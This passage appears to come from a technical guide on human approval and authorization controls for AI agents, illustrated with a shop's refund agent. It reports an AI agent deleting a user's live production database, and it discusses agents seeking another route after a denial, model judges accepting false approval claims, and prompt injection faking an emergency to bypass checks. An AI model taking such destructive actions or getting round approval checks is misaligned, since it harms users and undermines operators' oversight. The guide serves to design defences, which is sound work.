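Fewer requests would reduce the delay and the work, but each way of reducing them removes a check or moves it elsewhere. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent worked, 16 let users set boundaries in advance, and 14 accepted written policies. Wang and colleagues argue that none of these methods provides strong protection with little effort. Approvals protect well but tire people, and boundaries take less work but tend to widen over time.

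They placed the methods on this scale by judgment, not measurement, but Yan's experiment fits the trade-off, since its standing rules led to fewer prompts and blocked less overreach.

A narrower tool leaves the agent fewer risky choices. The shop could add a tool named `refund_returned_order` that accepts only an order number. It would take the amount and the card from the order record and work only after the warehouse had scanned the returned item. The shop might then let refunds of up to $1,000 through this tool without a lead's approval. The protection would depend on the scan, so a thief who returned a box of bricks could get a refund unless somebody opened the box. The shop would also have to keep `issue_refund` behind its existing rules, or the agent could use that tool instead.

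PromptQL's *How to Make an AI Wait for Human Approval Before Acting* (2026), from a company that sells an AI assistant, suggests requiring approval only for actions that change something or send a message. The agent can read data and write drafts freely. This removes many pointless approval requests, but reading isn't always harmless. An agent that can read every customer record without approval can put one customer's address in its reply to another.

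Sandboxing lets an agent act without asking, within set limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports 84% fewer permission prompts in the company's internal use of Claude Code, but doesn't give the number of prompts, the period or the method. The sandbox limits which folders a command can change and which servers it can contact. Anthropic says both limits are necessary, because an agent with open network access could send out secret files, and one with access to every file could break out of the sandbox.

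The sandbox's boundary has to be in the right place. Wang and colleagues attribute the Replit agent's deletion of a user's live database to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to production data. Sandboxing also does little for refunds, since a refund has to reach the payment service outside the sandbox. The shop could sandbox an agent that prepares sales reports, but the 84% figure can't be used to estimate how many refund requests would remain.

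With plan approval, the lead decides once on a whole task. If the shop recalls a faulty kettle, an agent can propose a list of 40 orders to refund at $120 each, and the lead can check it. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than prompts for single actions, so people may read plans more carefully. However, a plan in ordinary language is only another instruction to the model, so the enforcement point needs the order numbers, amounts and cards in a form it can check. It should send any refund outside the list to a lead and, as with a single approval, look up each order again before paying.

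A time-limited grant covers calls that nobody can list in advance. The lead might allow refunds for the recalled kettle until five o'clock, capped at $150 each and $3,000 in total. The total matters most, because it limits what the shop can lose if a thief learns about the grant.

Permanent grants tend to become too broad. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had added their own rule for shell commands by June 2026. It reports that 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can do almost anything. Auto mode ignores such rules. Anthropic also says Claude Code's prompts offer a "don't ask again" option only when they can show everything it would allow. Wang and colleagues found only two products, Cursor and OpenClaw, that offered any way to reduce an agent's permissions after they had expanded.

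Batching puts several requests on one card. If the server posts a card every 30 minutes, the leads get at most 16 interruptions in an eight-hour day instead of 200, but each refund waits an extra 15 minutes on average. Leads can notice patterns in a batch that they would miss on single cards, such as four refunds to the same address. But they may also be tempted to press "Approve all" when one refund in the middle is bad. The approval experiments described earlier showed people one action at a time, so they didn't measure how often this would happen. The card should have a separate choice for each refund, and the server should keep large refunds out of the batch.

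Finally, a program can estimate the risk of each action and ask a person only about the dangerous ones. Wang and colleagues consider this the only principled answer to approval fatigue. They cite RTBAS, a research system that stopped every targeted attack in controlled tests and made the agent only 2% less useful, but write that the approach has "zero production adoption".

That is no longer true. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. OpenAI's Codex has a similar mode, Auto-review. Auto mode still differs from the proposal in that it usually denies a risky action and lets the agent look for another way, while Wang and colleagues would send the action to a person. Their version suits refunds better, since an honest customer with a $400 claim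 needs somebody who can approve it.

### When a backend or a lead doesn't answer

Each required backend adds a possible point of failure. If the engine, the fraud service and Slack each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all three work together 99.7% of the time. Over a 30-day month, the full chain is down for about two hours, compared with 43 minutes for one service. Refunds up to $100 don't need Slack, so they should continue when only Slack is down.

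Yan's proxy sends calls to a person when an automatic backend fails, which works for one user watching one agent but not at the shop's volume. If the shop used a model judge for all 5,000 daily calls and the judge failed for one hour of an eight-hour day, the leads would receive 625 requests. Reading them would take nearly six hours with the longer message, so the leads could keep up only by approving requests without reading them. The shop should block refunds during the outage and let order lookups continue under the fixed rules.

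An outage also shouldn't make someone approve the same action twice. If a lead has approved the $400 refund but the engine is down when the server repeats its check, the server can keep the approval and retry the check until the approval expires.

People are unavailable more often than servers. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one lead on duty at all times would take more than four full-time employees, even if the requests filled only an hour or two each day. A small shop can instead tell customers at night that a lead will answer in the morning, and set those requests to expire at noon. It shouldn't raise the automatic limit overnight, because thieves would soon learn to send their requests then.

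During working hours, the reminders and second approver described earlier should cover most absences. The shop can also track the share of requests that expire. If that share rises every Monday, the shop needs another lead that day.

### Emergency access

Sometimes the shop has to act while the authorization system is down. It then needs a way around the normal checks, which engineers call break-glass access, after the glass cover on a fire alarm. For refunds, the simplest form is a login at the payment company that two managers can use to issue refunds by hand. The agent must have no access to this login, because an attacker could use prompt injection to fake an emergency and get the agent to bypass the checks.

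This login shouldn't depend on the systems it replaces. If the managers signed in through the same identity provider that the approval server uses, one failure would lock them out of both. The shop should test the login every few months, set it to alert the other manager whenever one of them uses it, and review every emergency refund the next day.

Manual refunds made during an outage can cause new mistakes once the system is running again. The second refund on order 1182 went out because the agent's server hadn't detected the one made by phone. Staff should therefore enter each manual refund in the order record, and the agent should stay paused until they have finished.

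An emergency may also require stopping the agent at once. The person on duty should be able to revoke its payment credential without waiting for permission, because a needless pause does far less harm than an hour of fraudulent refunds.

### Introducing a policy in dry-run mode

A new policy will probably contain mistakes, so the shop should first try it in dry-run mode, with the old rules still in force. If the agent has no old rules, a lead should approve every refund during the trial. If the shop sets Uchibeke's service to fail open during the trial, the log records that it did.

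The dry run also supplies the missing numbers for the delay formula. If it shows that 10% of calls would need approval instead of the assumed 4%, the leads would receive 500 requests a day and need 4.6 hours to read them with the longer message. A 50-call session would take about 25 minutes longer. The shop can correct the rules or find more leads before any customer has to wait.

Someone has to compare the logged decisions with what should have happened. If a lead checks 1,000 honest refunds and finds none that the new policy would have denied, the true rate of such mistakes is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence, provided that later refunds are similar. The same trial gives little evidence about fraud, because at two harmful requests a day, collecting even 50 would take weeks. The shop should therefore add invented ones, such as a request for a refund to the wrong card.

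A dry run can't show how the agent reacts to a denial, because the agent never receives one. The shop can first enforce the policy for one product category and watch whether the agent explains the refusal or tries another way to issue the refund. It should keep the previous version of the rules ready. It should also set an end date for the dry run, because without one the log may record correct denials for months while the shop pays every refund.

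### The four backends compared

The table uses figures from this and earlier sections. Most of these figures come from vendors or small experiments. An organization that combines several backends also has to deal with the typical failures of each.

| | Webhook | Policy engine | Model judge | Chat approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 53 ms at one hosted service, plus the network | microseconds for simple rules, plus the connection | one model call, perhaps 50–200 ms or more | minutes to hours |
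| Record | two logs that an investigator has to match | input, answer and rule version, so an auditor can repeat the decision | a verdict, and a reason that may not be the real one | who answered and when, if the server saves it outside the chat |
| Operator's work | running the service, managing keys, handling retries | writing and testing rules, supplying correct facts | writing instructions, checking samples of verdicts | 0.9 to 1.8 hours per 200 requests, plus cover for absences |
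| Typical failure | a timeout lets a call through or causes a second payment | a wrong limit or a missing fact gives the same wrong answer every time | it accepts a false claim of approval, or its verdict changes between identical calls | a tired lead approves a bad refund, or nobody answers |
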